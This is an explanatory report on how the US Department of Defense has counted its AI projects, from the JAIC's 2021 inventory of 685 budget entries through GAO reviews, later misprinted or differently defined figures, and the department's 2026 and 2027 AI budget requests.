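# How many artificial intelligence projects the US Department of Defense has

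## Where does the figure of 685 AI projects come from?

The figure comes from an inventory that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the main artificial intelligence (AI) office of the US Department of Defense (DoD), sent to Congress in April 2021. The JAIC had gone through the department's budget documents and found 685 entries that involved AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made the number public on 17 February 2022 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report on AI in weapon systems. DoD marked the inventory as controlled unclassified information, a label that restricts its circulation, so nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from GAO.

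DoD is the US military department, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. It set up the JAIC in June 2018 to speed up the adoption of AI across the armed forces, and the centre's budget rose from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $278 million in fiscal year 2021. The JAIC began with small AI demonstrations of its own and from November 2020 turned more to helping other parts of DoD with theirs. The JAIC produced the count of 685, but DoD was already replacing the centre by the time GAO published the figure. In December 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office started work as the JAIC's successor on 1 February 2022.

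Congress funds DoD through separate accounts, and all 685 entries come from two of them. The research and development account pays for scientific research and the development of new military technology, and the procurement account pays for buying, manufacturing and modifying weapon systems and their parts. The JAIC left out the operations and maintenance account, which pays for current operations, the upkeep of equipment and civilian salaries. It also left out everything classified.

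### Why Congress asked for a list

A similar total was already circulating in 2018. That April, Michael Griffin, then under secretary for research and engineering, told the House Armed Services Committee that he had heard of "592 separate AI-related projects" and that DoD needed to bring some focus to them, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Has 600 AI Projects Needs Out of the Dog House*. The difference between 592 and 685 can't be read as growth, because Griffin was repeating a number someone had given him and the JAIC later built its list by a new method.

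DoD's own auditors had doubts about the early lists. The department's cost-assessment office had asked for the names of AI projects in April 2018. A year later the Inspector General, DoD's internal watchdog, asked 23 DoD organisations for the same information and compared the answers. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) found that the cost-assessment office's list included projects that were no longer running, and that DoD had no standard definition of AI. The auditors argued that without a reliable baseline of active projects, the JAIC could not track DoD's AI work or bring together people working on the same problem. For example, the Marine Corps was developing a technology to identify marines at risk of suicide, and the Army was using data analytics for a similar purpose. The auditors thought the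 two services could build one tool that any service might use.

In August 2019, the office of the chief information officer, which then oversaw the JAIC, told the Inspector General that it already required DoD organisations to report AI projects in their annual information technology budget exhibit. It also promised a biannual review of the AI portfolio, with the first due in mid-2020, according to C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020).

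Congress stepped in that December. The order appears in the explanatory statement that accompanied the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a very large spending law, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence Coordination". Lawmakers supported DoD's AI activities, but the text in the Congressional Record (2020) records their concern about "a lack of coordination among the myriad of artificial intelligence programs" in the department and the services. They directed the head of the JAIC to give the congressional defense committees an inventory of all AI activities within 120 days of the Act becoming law. For each programme they wanted:

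- its appropriation, project and line number, which together locate it in the defense budget;
- its current funding and its funding in the future years defense program, DoD's multi-year spending plan;
- its academic or industry partners, if it had any;
- any planned transition partner, meaning the organisation due to take over the technology once its developers have finished.

At the time, Army Times' *Congress wants an inventory of all AI projects at the Pentagon* connected the order with the Inspector General's audit. The connection is plausible because both documents raise concerns about coordination, although lawmakers did not cite the audit in the order. The information lawmakers requested also had a lasting effect on the number. They asked where each programme sat in the budget, how much it cost and who was involved, but not whether the system worked or whether service members were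 using it.

### How the JAIC compiled the inventory

The JAIC began work in January 2021 and reported in April. AI seldom has its own budget line, and JAIC staff told Congress that it is hard to track as an investment because it is a capability embedded in other systems. For instance, an aircraft programme may pay for target-recognition software that the budget doesn't list separately from the aircraft. This account comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a second report with the same main title, which covers DoD's AI strategy and the inventory.

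The JAIC used the unclassified budget documents for research and development and for procurement, which were machine-readable. It said it left out the documents for operations and maintenance and for classified programmes because DoD had not yet fully converted them into a usable dataset.

It also drew on the information technology reporting that the chief information officer already required. Of the 685 entries, 135 (about a fifth) had appeared in the President's information technology budget submission for fiscal year 2021. DoD's reporting rules probably explain many of the omissions, because they exempted organisations from listing information technology investments embedded in weapon systems, in the force structure of the services, and in programmes outside command, control and communications, on the ground that such investments are not readily identifiable in the budget. The AI component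 of a drone could therefore be missing from the information technology submission but appear in the research and development documents that the JAIC reviewed.

JAIC staff then sorted what they found into three categories: core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling. They took the scheme from a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018.

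The public version of GAO's strategy report omits the detailed method, the definitions of the three categories and the examples of each. GAO issued a restricted version on 16 February 2022 (GAO-22-104516SU), then removed the parts DoD deemed sensitive before publishing the rest in March. As a result, nobody outside government can repeat the search, or tell how the JAIC decided that an entry involved AI or how it treated a programme that drew money from both research and development and procurement. The JAIC, assessing its own work, described the process as repeatable, and as more effective and efficient than earlier attempts by its own staff and the chief information officer. That may well be right, given the state of the 2018 list.

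The inventory also met only part of the order. The JAIC could not give Congress funding figures for AI. It postponed improving its data on industry and academic contracts and on transition partners, and planned to meet those remaining requirements by August 2022.

### The count by military service

GAO printed the following breakdown in an appendix to its weapon-systems report. The bottom row adds up the columns.

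| DoD component | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force, including Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other DoD entities | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| All components | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The JAIC counted Air Force and Space Force projects together. "Other DoD entities" includes the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct military operations, and other components that GAO did not name.

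The Army and the Navy together account for 447 entries, nearly two thirds of the list. The Air Force has about a third as many as the Army. This is weak evidence that the Air Force was doing less with AI, because the table counts budget entries regardless of their size. A service that divides its research among many projects will have more entries than one that funds a few big programmes, even if it spends less.

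Of the 685 entries, 602 (88 per cent) come from research and development and 83 from procurement. GAO noted that this fits what DoD officials had told its auditors, that most of the department's AI was still in development. The Navy has 39 of the procurement entries, nearly half. They make up 18 per cent of the Navy's total, compared with 10 per cent for the Army. The Marine Corps has a slightly higher procurement share than the Navy, but only 33 entries in total.

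GAO also compared the project titles in the inventory with DoD's list of major weapon systems for fiscal year 2021, and found that 17 of the 88 systems had AI projects clearly linked to them. The 17 included the MQ-9 drone and the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a military truck. Most of the 685 projects were not yet tied to a particular system, though many could serve several. Comparing titles will miss any project whose name does not mention its intended weapon, so 17 is better read as a minimum.

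### What GAO published and what it checked

The two public GAO reports are easy to confuse because both appeared in early 2022 and discuss the inventory, but GAO wrote them in response to different requests from Congress.

The weapon-systems report, GAO-22-104765 of 17 February, went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. GAO examined how AI differs from ordinary software, how far DoD had got with AI for warfighting, and how DoD was addressing obstacles such as slow acquisition, a shortage of skilled staff and a lack of usable data. GAO interviewed officials from more than 20 DoD organisations and used the inventory as one piece of evidence of how mature the technology was. The table by service appears in this report.

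GAO wrote the strategy report, GAO-22-105834 of 30 March, in response to a provision in a House Armed Services Committee report. GAO assessed DoD's AI strategies, its effort to identify and report AI activities, and how its organisations worked together, partly by surveying 39 of them. This is the report to consult on how the inventory came about, as it includes the January start date and the 135 entries from information technology reporting. It also describes the unit more carefully, as 685 "project and line item accounts" that include AI-related activities, while the weapon-systems report uses the term "AI projects". GAO made seven recommendations, including one for a high-level plan for completing the inventory, and DoD agreed with all of them.

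GAO did not make its own count in either report. For the weapon-systems report, its auditors analysed the JAIC's data and judged them "sufficiently reliable" only for showing how the identified projects were divided between research and development and procurement, and which of them had ties to major weapon systems. GAO did not certify the total of 685, and it stated in the same report that the number does not fully reflect the projects under way. For the strategy report, the auditors compared the JAIC's process and plans with federal standards for internal control and with GAO's own guide to managing software projects. They did not search the budget documents again to check the figure of 685.

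A rounded version of the total came out before GAO published the figure. On 13 July 2021 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, told a technology conference in Washington that more than 600 AI efforts were in progress, "significantly more than just a year ago", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He was probably rounding down the JAIC's total, which was then three months old. His claim of growth is harder to assess because the JAIC had changed its method during that year, and a better search finds more projects even if no new ones have started.

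The figure of 685 spread through the defense press within days of GAO's first report, with small changes. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* gave it as "at least 685 projects" and warned that the data were incomplete. The article also said that 23 Army projects had become procurement programmes, whereas GAO's table shows only that the procurement account funded them. On 22 February 2022, C4ISRNET wrote that DoD "is juggling more than 685" projects. This opening sentence used the present tense for a budget count that was ten months old, though the article later explained that the count covered only two kinds of funding and came from an April 2021 inventory.

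## What counted as an AI project, and what was left out?

Each of the 685 entries was a project or line item in the defense budget that included some AI-related activity. The JAIC therefore counted budget entries, and their number can be very different from the number of AI systems.

An entry might be a programme that is almost entirely AI, or a large programme in which AI does one job among many. Project Maven, which DoD set up in 2017 to detect objects of interest in surveillance video, is close to the first kind. The Advanced Battle Management System is an example of the second. The Air Force designed it to give commanders a real-time picture of threats, and AI supplies only part of that picture. If each had one entry, they would count equally toward the total.

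A single entry can also hold many projects in the everyday sense. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, had awarded 26 projects by May 2021 under one scheme for testing new AI concepts. If the budget funds that scheme through one entry, the inventory would count all 26 as one project.

### Core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling

DoD withheld its definitions of the JAIC's three categories, so outsiders have to infer what the categories mean from other public documents, none of which is conclusive.

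The nearest public definition of core AI is a civilian one, and DoD may define it differently. In its accounts of non-defense research, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks, uses "Core AI" for investments "with a primary emphasis on AI R&D" and "AI Crosscut" for investments that mainly concern something else but include AI. In one federal request for $3.1 billion of AI research money, $1.9 billion was core AI and $1.2 billion was crosscut, according to ExecutiveGov, so a total limited to core AI would have left out nearly two fifths of the money.

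The best clue to the other two categories is a GAO report of October 2026, which groups DoD's activities as "developing, integrating, and supporting AI". These verbs fit the older labels well. Core AI would be the development of AI itself, an AI-enabled programme would integrate AI into something larger, and AI-enabling work would supply what AI needs to function. The battle management system would then be AI-enabled. The Joint Common Foundation, a platform the JAIC was building so that DoD organisations could share data and develop AI in one place, would be AI-enabling. The match is an inference from the wording, and the classifications of these two examples are not DoD's own.

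The category for supporting work fits the broad view of AI taken by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which recommended the scheme. The Commission's mandate, set out in *The Final Report*, covered "artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies", and it described AI as a set of technologies that also requires talent, data and hardware. All of these matter for planning investment, but someone counting the military's AI systems would probably leave out a data platform, even a necessary one. Neither of GAO's 2022 reports gives the number of entries in each category, so readers can't subtract the AI-enabling ones from the 685.

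DoD kept using at least one of the labels, requesting $1.1 billion for "core AI" in fiscal year 2023, according to HSToday's report on a later GAO study. Dividing that sum by 685 would not give an average cost per project, because the request covers only one of the three categories included in the count.

### Competing definitions of AI

The categories only help if people agree on what AI is. DoD's 2018 AI strategy defined it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions or taking action. This definition is broad enough to include software that follows rules written by experts, as long as the task would otherwise need an expert.

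In its weapon-systems report, GAO used "AI" more narrowly, to mean machine learning unless it noted otherwise. In machine learning, a program learns to perform a task from data that developers give it. As an example of an older kind of AI, GAO cites aircraft maintenance software that diagnoses malfunctions using rules supplied by maintenance professionals. That software fits the 2018 definition but not the meaning GAO used in most of the report. GAO did not remove entries of this kind from the inventory, so the report's general remarks about AI and its figure of 685 may refer to somewhat different sets of technology.

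The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave a third definition, under which AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Such a system perceives an environment, turns those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options. The definition does not refer to human intelligence. This helps when comparing counts over time, because people tend to stop thinking of a task as one that needs intelligence once software does it routinely.

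On paper, DoD had settled the matter before the JAIC started its inventory. A memorandum of March 2020 recorded that the department's AI steering group had approved the 2018 wording for use throughout DoD. In practice many officials used something else. GAO surveyed 61 people at 39 DoD organisations between June and October 2021 and received 54 completed responses, a rate of 89 per cent. Respondents gave the following sources for their definition of AI:

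| Source of the definition | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | 50% |
| DoD's 2018 AI strategy | 24% |
| Another strategy or guidance document | 13% |
| The respondent's own organisation | 9% |

So only about a quarter used the definition that DoD had officially adopted. GAO concluded that the department had no consistent definition of AI or method for identifying, tracking or reporting it. The high response rate strengthens this finding, although the percentages refer to individuals, and some organisations had more than one person in the survey.

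JAIC staff sorted the entries centrally rather than adding up 39 organisations' answers, so the survey does not show that the JAIC mixed several definitions in its own count. Disagreement about what counts as AI could still have affected the result through the budget documents. If one programme's staff call their image-recognition software AI and another's call theirs automated processing, a search of the documents may find only the first programme.

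DoD responded to the criticism on 1 September 2023, when the CDAO issued a memorandum called *Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Lexicon*. The memorandum described common terminology as key to the department's AI goals and aligned DoD's vocabulary for data management with that of the intelligence agencies. Officials told GAO that they would build on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for AI terms. GAO accepted this and closed its recommendation on common terminology as implemented.

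This is a fair response to GAO's recommendation for guidance and a timeline, but it can't correct the 2021 count, which was more than two years old by then. A glossary also doesn't settle how much AI a programme needs for the whole programme to count as an AI project. In its work on DoD's AI workforce, GAO separately recommended consistent AI terminology, and DoD has only partially addressed that recommendation. DoD replaced its 2018 strategy in November 2023, but the basic definition of AI that GAO attributed to the department in October 2026 is still almost word for word the 2018 one.

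### What the JAIC could not include

JAIC officials told GAO they expected to find more AI projects once they could analyse the budget documents for operations and maintenance and for classified work, which were not yet machine-readable. They could not estimate how many more.

The inventory probably omits some of the AI that DoD personnel were using day to day, because it lacks operations and maintenance data. GAO's list of potential uses outside combat includes predicting maintenance needs, resolving unmatched financial transactions and vetting security clearances. Operations and maintenance money could fund any of these once the software is in service. It also funded the operating budget of the JAIC, which compiled the inventory, so the JAIC itself was not fully included.

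The same gap weakens one of the inventory's best-known results, that 88 per cent of the entries came from research and development. The JAIC compared research with procurement but had no data from the account that supports technology after DoD has bought it, so the comparison makes DoD's AI look less mature than it is. DoD officials may well have been right that most of the department's AI was still in development, but the 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

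Less information is available about classified work. Much of DoD's AI for warfighting at the time was for analysing intelligence, which suggests that the omission could be substantial. All four defense intelligence organisations that answered the survey also told GAO that classification or data-sharing policies hindered their work with the JAIC.

For the projects that were listed, the budget documents usually didn't describe the AI's purpose or give its share of the project's cost. Nobody could sort the 685 projects by use, such as targeting, logistics or medicine, or tell major efforts from minor ones. The JAIC also could not identify which projects were related or addressed similar problems. This mattered because lawmakers had ordered the inventory out of concern about poor coordination.

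The JAIC planned to add operations and maintenance, classified activities and funding in a second phase. The official leading the project warned GAO that the information for Congress might be incomplete again.

### Whether 685 is too high or too low

Several errors lower the count, most obviously the missing accounts. The JAIC could also have missed AI inside a programme whose budget documents never mention it, and small efforts may have no entry of their own. In December 2020, for instance, the Air Force tested Artuu, an AI system responsible for finding enemy launchers during a simulated mission on a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. An Air Force laboratory had developed it in 35 days, and work that quick can start and finish between two annual budgets.

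Other errors could raise the count. One effort may receive money through two entries, and the JAIC had no way to link related entries and remove duplicates. The AI-enabling category may have included data and computing projects that many people would not call AI. A large programme with a very small AI component would also count in full.

GAO considered the total too low. That is almost certainly true for budget entries that involve AI, assuming the JAIC sorted the unclassified entries reasonably well. It is less clear for distinct AI projects, because nobody outside government can tell whether the duplicates and loosely related entries outnumber the projects the JAIC missed. "At least 685" is a sensible description of the budget entries, but "at least 685 AI systems" overstates what is known.

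Scarlet Dragon, an Army project, shows how much the total depends on the counting rule. The Army was developing AI that recognises targets, using data from Project Maven, and testing it in live-fire drills every 90 days. An Army official told GAO that Maven paid for roughly 70 per cent of the work. An Army programme called Tactical Radio Application Extension paid for the rest. The inventory's entries are not public, so the following only illustrates how Scarlet Dragon might be counted.

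| Counting rule | Entries for Scarlet Dragon |
|---|---:|
| Count only efforts that have their own budget entry | 0 |
| Count each effort once, under its main source of money | 1 |
| Count every budget entry that pays for the effort | 2 |

The count of zero is correct if Scarlet Dragon has no budget entry of its own, which seems likely because two other programmes pay for it. The count of two is correct if each of those programmes has a single entry.

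The last rule is the closest to GAO's description of the inventory, but its result is still uncertain. The radio programme's name doesn't suggest AI, so the JAIC could have found it only if the budget documents described the targeting work. Maven would have been listed with or without Scarlet Dragon, so the Army project would have added at most one to the total.

The rule also affects which part of DoD a project is counted under. Maven belonged to the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, which is not part of any military service. If the JAIC had counted Scarlet Dragon once, under its main funding source, an Army project would have appeared in GAO's table under "Other DoD entities".

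## What have later counts found?

In March 2025, nearly four years after the JAIC sent its inventory to Congress, a market analysis still gave 685 as the current number of DoD's AI projects. DoD starts, merges and drops programmes every year, so the list behind the number was well out of date by then. The Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for data and AI development, is one example. DoD had moved key parts of it to Advana, another of its data platforms, by January 2023, and in September 2025 the CDAO confirmed to GAO that the department had stopped supporting the Foundation.

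Newer figures do exist. The largest, 868, is probably a misprint of the old one, and the latest official figure, 378, counts something else.

### The figures of 868 and "more than 800"

In *The U.S. Military Bets Big on Artificial Intelligence*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein wrote that the Pentagon was "currently funding a whopping 868 separate artificial intelligence projects". The piece is undated, but it mentions the upcoming retirement of General Mark Milley, who stepped down as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the end of September 2023. Klippenstein cited his own new article for the news site The Intercept as the source.

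That article, The Intercept's *Pentagon's Budget Is So Bloated That It Needs an AI Program* (20 September 2023), gives a different total, 686. It credits the count to the National Academy of Sciences and says the count excludes classified work. The Intercept may have first printed 868 and later corrected it, but the article names no other source for the count.

The source is almost certainly the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the Air Force tests AI. It reproduces GAO's table of the 2021 inventory by military service, without a total. The five rows add up to 686 because the "Other DoD Entities" row lists 117 research projects and 8 procurement projects but mistakenly gives their total as 126, where GAO had 125. The Navy row also lists 38 procurement projects instead of 39, but its total is correct. The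 text next to the table dates the data to April 2021, but the table's title is "Current DoD AI Efforts", which may be why The Intercept wrote that DoD was "currently" funding the projects.

So 686 is the 2021 inventory count with one error, and 868 is most likely 686 with the sixes and eights swapped. The swap is an inference from the digits, but it would explain why Klippenstein cited an article with a different number. If the inference is right, 868 is a miscopied count of DoD's budget entries as of April 2021, about halfway through fiscal year 2021, and is not evidence of growth by 2023.

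In late 2023, the Associated Press reported that DoD's portfolio "boasts more than 800 AI-related unclassified projects", many of them still in testing. The report, which Newsday carried, gave no source for the number. It could have come from Klippenstein, who had published his own count a few weeks earlier, or from a DoD official with access to an unpublished count. The report mentions the National Academies' study, but only on immature testing standards, and nothing in the study's table would produce a total above 800. Without a source, the figure is only weak evidence that DoD had more projects than in 2021.

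### What happened to the promised inventory

DoD could have established how many AI projects it has by finishing the inventory. The JAIC had planned a second phase to fill the gaps in its first list, and the plans included an AI Inventory Portfolio Analytics Tool. GAO was concerned that this work had no overall schedule, and in March 2022 it recommended a high-level plan or roadmap covering all the requirements, activities and milestones for the inventory and the related budget data.

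CDAO officials said they would produce one by the end of 2022. GAO eventually accepted a plan that DoD had drawn up for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' budgets and management. OMB had asked DoD for a plan to capture its AI investments after the White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. DoD's response included a roadmap with milestones, durations and estimated completion dates. GAO judged that this met the intent of its recommendation and closed it as implemented.

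GAO reasonably closed the recommendation as "implemented", since it had asked for a plan and DoD had supplied one. But DoD could satisfy the recommendation without finishing the inventory, so "implemented" doesn't mean the inventory is complete. GAO's explanation for the closure mentions neither a completed inventory nor the analytics tool.

DoD did not publish its 2021 inventory and does not appear to have published a successor. When GAO gave a department-wide number in 2026, it relied on what CDAO officials told it, which suggests that it had no published inventory to cite. DoD may still have an updated list that, like the 2021 one, it has not published.

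GAO recommended that DoD define in writing who is responsible for what when its organisations work together on AI, and it still lists that recommendation as open. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the directive meant to set out the roles of the services and agencies. The CDAO depends on them for information about their AI, so unclear responsibilities could make it harder to get a complete count.

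### The 378 use cases reported for February 2026

The newest official figure for the whole department is 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported this number, and GAO included it in a report of 14 October 2026 (GAO-27-107837). GAO describes a use case as a specific scenario where AI is employed, such as Maven's analysis of imagery and video. The report mainly concerns "Responsible AI", DoD's approach to making its AI systems safe and trustworthy, and gives the number as background.

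*GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the officials thought the actual total was probably higher than 378. They had based the figure on the data available in February and were seeking more information. The figure is therefore best read as the number of cases the CDAO knew about at the time. It is unclear from press accounts of the GAO report whether the figure includes classified uses, or how many of the 378 systems were in service.

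For the same report, GAO surveyed ten DoD components about one use case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command among them. Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks in the selected case, and four said theirs had not. GAO cautioned that the ten cases do not show how common such answers would be across the department.

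The Defense Health Agency, the part of the DoD that runs military hospitals and clinics, has since reported more AI projects than the 378 use cases given for the entire department. According to *Defense Health Agency reports widespread AI adoption* (Dille, 2026), the agency's first annual report describes more than 400 projects, ranging from clinical care to administration. Some may have started after February, and others may be research that the CDAO would not call a use case. Even so, 378 seems unlikely to be close to the total for all the services and agencies, and the health figure supports the officials' view that they were missing cases.

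The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports an earlier count of military medicine projects. In January 2024, the office of the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs identified over 120 active projects, including predictive models for mental health and image processing for radiology. The increase from about 120 to more than 400 in under three years probably reflects some real growth, but how much is uncertain because different offices produced the two counts and may have used different rules for what to include.

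### The federal inventory of AI use cases

Civilian agencies report their AI use cases to OMB every year, and OMB publishes the combined list. The 2023 list had 710 use cases. FedScoop reported that the first release of the 2024 list had 1,757, from 37 agencies. The 2025 list has 3,611, from 56 agencies.

None of these totals includes DoD. OMB confirmed that DoD and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting, and that other agencies need not report national security uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies, including DoD, it had inventories to review from only 11 because of the same exemption.

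The exemption may not have covered every kind of reporting. The CIO Council's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to list their use cases and to submit metrics on those they did not have to list individually. If the metrics requirement applied to DoD, the department may have given OMB summary figures for that year, but the federal totals do not include them.

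DoD's counts have also been checked less by outsiders than those of civilian agencies. GAO examined whether the inventories of 23 major civilian agencies were comprehensive and accurate. It left DoD out because it had recently published other reports on the department's AI, but those reports did not check the 2021 entries in a similar way.

News outlets disagree about how fast the federal total is growing. Government Executive reported a rise of 105 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while FedScoop reported nearly 70 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different totals for 2024. OMB first published 1,757 use cases for that year and later updated the list. The updated *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* has 2,133:

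- from 1,757 to 3,611 is an increase of about 105 per cent;
- from 2,133 to 3,611 is an increase of about 69 per cent.

The lower rate is better to quote because it uses the more complete total. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) mixes the two, giving 2,133 as the starting point but describing the increase as "more than double".

Even 69 per cent probably overstates how much the use of AI grew. The updated 2024 list covered 41 agencies, 15 fewer than the 2025 list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* attributes part of the growth in the inventories to clearer instructions from OMB and part to agencies using more AI. Agencies report their own uses, and some of their offices are unsure what to include. The list also covers systems at every stage, from planned to retired, and FedScoop put the retired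 share for 2025 at roughly 9 per cent.

The 2025 federal inventory gives a rough sense of scale for DoD's 378. It lists 447 use cases for the Department of Health and Human Services, 425 for NASA and 367 for the Department of Veterans Affairs, so DoD would rank third. That is surprisingly low for a department so much larger than any of these agencies, although one military use case could be far bigger than a civilian one.

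### Why 685, 868 and 378 do not form a trend

The three numbers do not show a trend in DoD's AI work. The apparent growth of about a quarter between 2021 and 2023 is probably due to a misprint. The apparent fall of more than half after 2023 comes from comparing budget entries with use cases, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

Maven, for example, had grown by late 2023 from processing drone video to analysing data from a wide range of sensors and human sources, according to the report in Newsday. If one budget entry paid for all of this, Maven would be one project in a count like the JAIC's. Someone counting use cases could list Maven once, as GAO's example implies, or list each of its jobs separately.

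A list of use cases could also include programs missing from the 685, because it can count them regardless of which account paid for them. GAMECHANGER, the main subject of The Intercept's article, helps DoD staff search more than 15,000 policy documents. It is clearly a use of AI, but the JAIC, which developed it, ran on operations and maintenance money, so the 685 may not include it.

Including or excluding research makes a larger difference. Most of the 2021 entries came from the research and development account, and a research project may be years away from any use. OMB's rules for civilian agencies exclude most research unless an agency is already using the results to control or significantly influence decisions. It is not clear whether the CDAO applied a similar rule to DoD's use cases. If it did, it would have left out much of what the JAIC counted.

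Many of the Air Force's 80 entries in the 2021 inventory might not qualify as use cases if the term requires a system in actual use, so its count could fall even if none of the work had stopped. The National Academies found in 2023 that, possibly apart from classified programmes, the Air Force had not yet acquired any modern AI through the standard process for major programmes. Its AI projects up to then were research, demonstrations, or prototypes and upgrades built into existing systems.

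The methods also differ. In 2021, JAIC staff searched the budget documents, while in 2026 the CDAO worked from the use-case data it had and was still looking for more. The CDAO's list can therefore grow simply because more offices respond.

The table gives the counts in order of date, with what each one measured.

| Date | Count | Unit | Scope | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 685 | Budget projects and line items | DoD, unclassified research and procurement | GAO |
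| September 2023 | 868 | Projects | DoD; probably the 2021 inventory with a misprint | Klippenstein |
| Late 2023 | More than 800 | Projects | DoD, unclassified; origin unknown | Newsday |
| January 2024 | Over 120 | Active projects | Military medicine | Defense Health Agency |
| 2024 | 1,757, later 2,133 | Use cases | Federal agencies without DoD | FedScoop; *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* |
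| 2025 | 3,611 | Use cases | Federal agencies without DoD | Government Executive |
| February 2026 | 378 | Use cases | DoD, incomplete | GAO |
| December 2026 | More than 400 | Projects | Defense Health Agency only | Dille |

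## How much does the department spend on AI, and how widely is it used?

No total cost exists for the 685 entries in the 2021 inventory because, as an official told GAO, the budget does not separate the cost of AI from the rest of a programme. For example, if the Army asked for $100 million for a vehicle that includes AI navigation software, the budget would not show how much of that was for the software.

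For its strategy report, GAO assessed nine of DoD's AI-related strategies and plans. None fully described the resources and investments involved, and four did not address them at all.

### Partial figures for 2019 to 2022

The JAIC's budget, the clearest figure from the period, was $89 million in fiscal year 2019, $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. That budget covers only one office, though, and the military services had most of the 685 entries.

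DoD also asked Congress for $841 million for AI in fiscal year 2021 and $874 million in 2022. A JAIC official told GAO that these requests included the JAIC's operating budget and some other money to buy or develop AI, but not all of DoD's AI investments. The increase was only 4 per cent, so these figures do not show rapid growth in AI spending, although GAO wrote that the 2022 request reflected the "rapidly growing importance of AI".

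Dividing $874 million by 685 does not give the average cost of a project, though the result is about $1.3 million. The $874 million was for the JAIC's operating budget and some other AI investments, not for the 685 entries as a group, and it probably omits much of the AI spending inside larger programmes. The years also differ, since the inventory covers fiscal year 2021. Using the $841 million for 2021 would fix only the difference in years.

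Even if the average were correct, few projects would have budgets close to it. In fiscal year 2021 the JAIC committed roughly $50 million to Smart Sensor, a prototype that identifies threats in a drone's video and sends the footage to analysts. That year's defense authorization act provided $250 million for Project Maven, nearly 200 times the supposed average.

### The requests for 2026 and 2027

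Recent budget requests contain much larger numbers, but they cover different things. DoD requested $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" for fiscal year 2026, according to its *Defense Budget Overview* (2025). Most of it was for vehicles: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, this was the first time DoD had shown autonomy as its own budget category, so there is no earlier official total to compare it with.

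The $13.4 billion is not a total for AI, because the category includes remotely piloted drones even if they have no AI on board, and it excludes software that analyses satellite images unless that software is part of an autonomous system.

The Pentagon's FY-26 request spread autonomy funding across 348 budget lines, according to *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025). That number comes from a search of the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". This method is closer to the JAIC's than a count of use cases is, because both count budget entries. But the 348 lines are for autonomy, so they can't show that DoD had fewer AI projects than in 2021.

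DoD requested $58.5 billion under the heading of AI for fiscal year 2027. The main parts listed in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) add up to $57.3 billion, so the table has a row for the remainder.

| Part of the fiscal year 2027 request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| "AI Arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| Putting AI into military systems and everyday work | 6.8 |
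| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| Research and development of AI | 2.2 |
| Not listed separately | 1.2 |
| Total | 58.5 |

In its summary of the request, DoD describes the $58.5 billion as an investment in AI and in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its effort to link information and decisions across the services. In a later chapter of the same book, it calls the whole sum an investment in AI, so anyone who quotes that chapter will count some command-and-control spending as AI.

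Nearly four fifths of the request is for infrastructure. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes government-owned computing, regional centres in the United States and abroad, and container-sized computers for units in the field. DoD argues that buying separate clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, as it does now, is inefficient and too expensive to continue. The argument is reasonable, but the money would mostly buy capacity for later work, so the request is a poor measure of how much AI is in service now.

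Much of the apparent 67-fold increase from $874 million in 2022 to $58.5 billion in 2027 comes from a wider category of spending. The older figure was a partial total, while the newer one includes data centres and command systems. The closest match to the 2022 figure is perhaps the $2.2 billion for research and development, which is about two and a half times as large. This comparison is still rough because the 2022 request also included the JAIC's running costs and some purchases.

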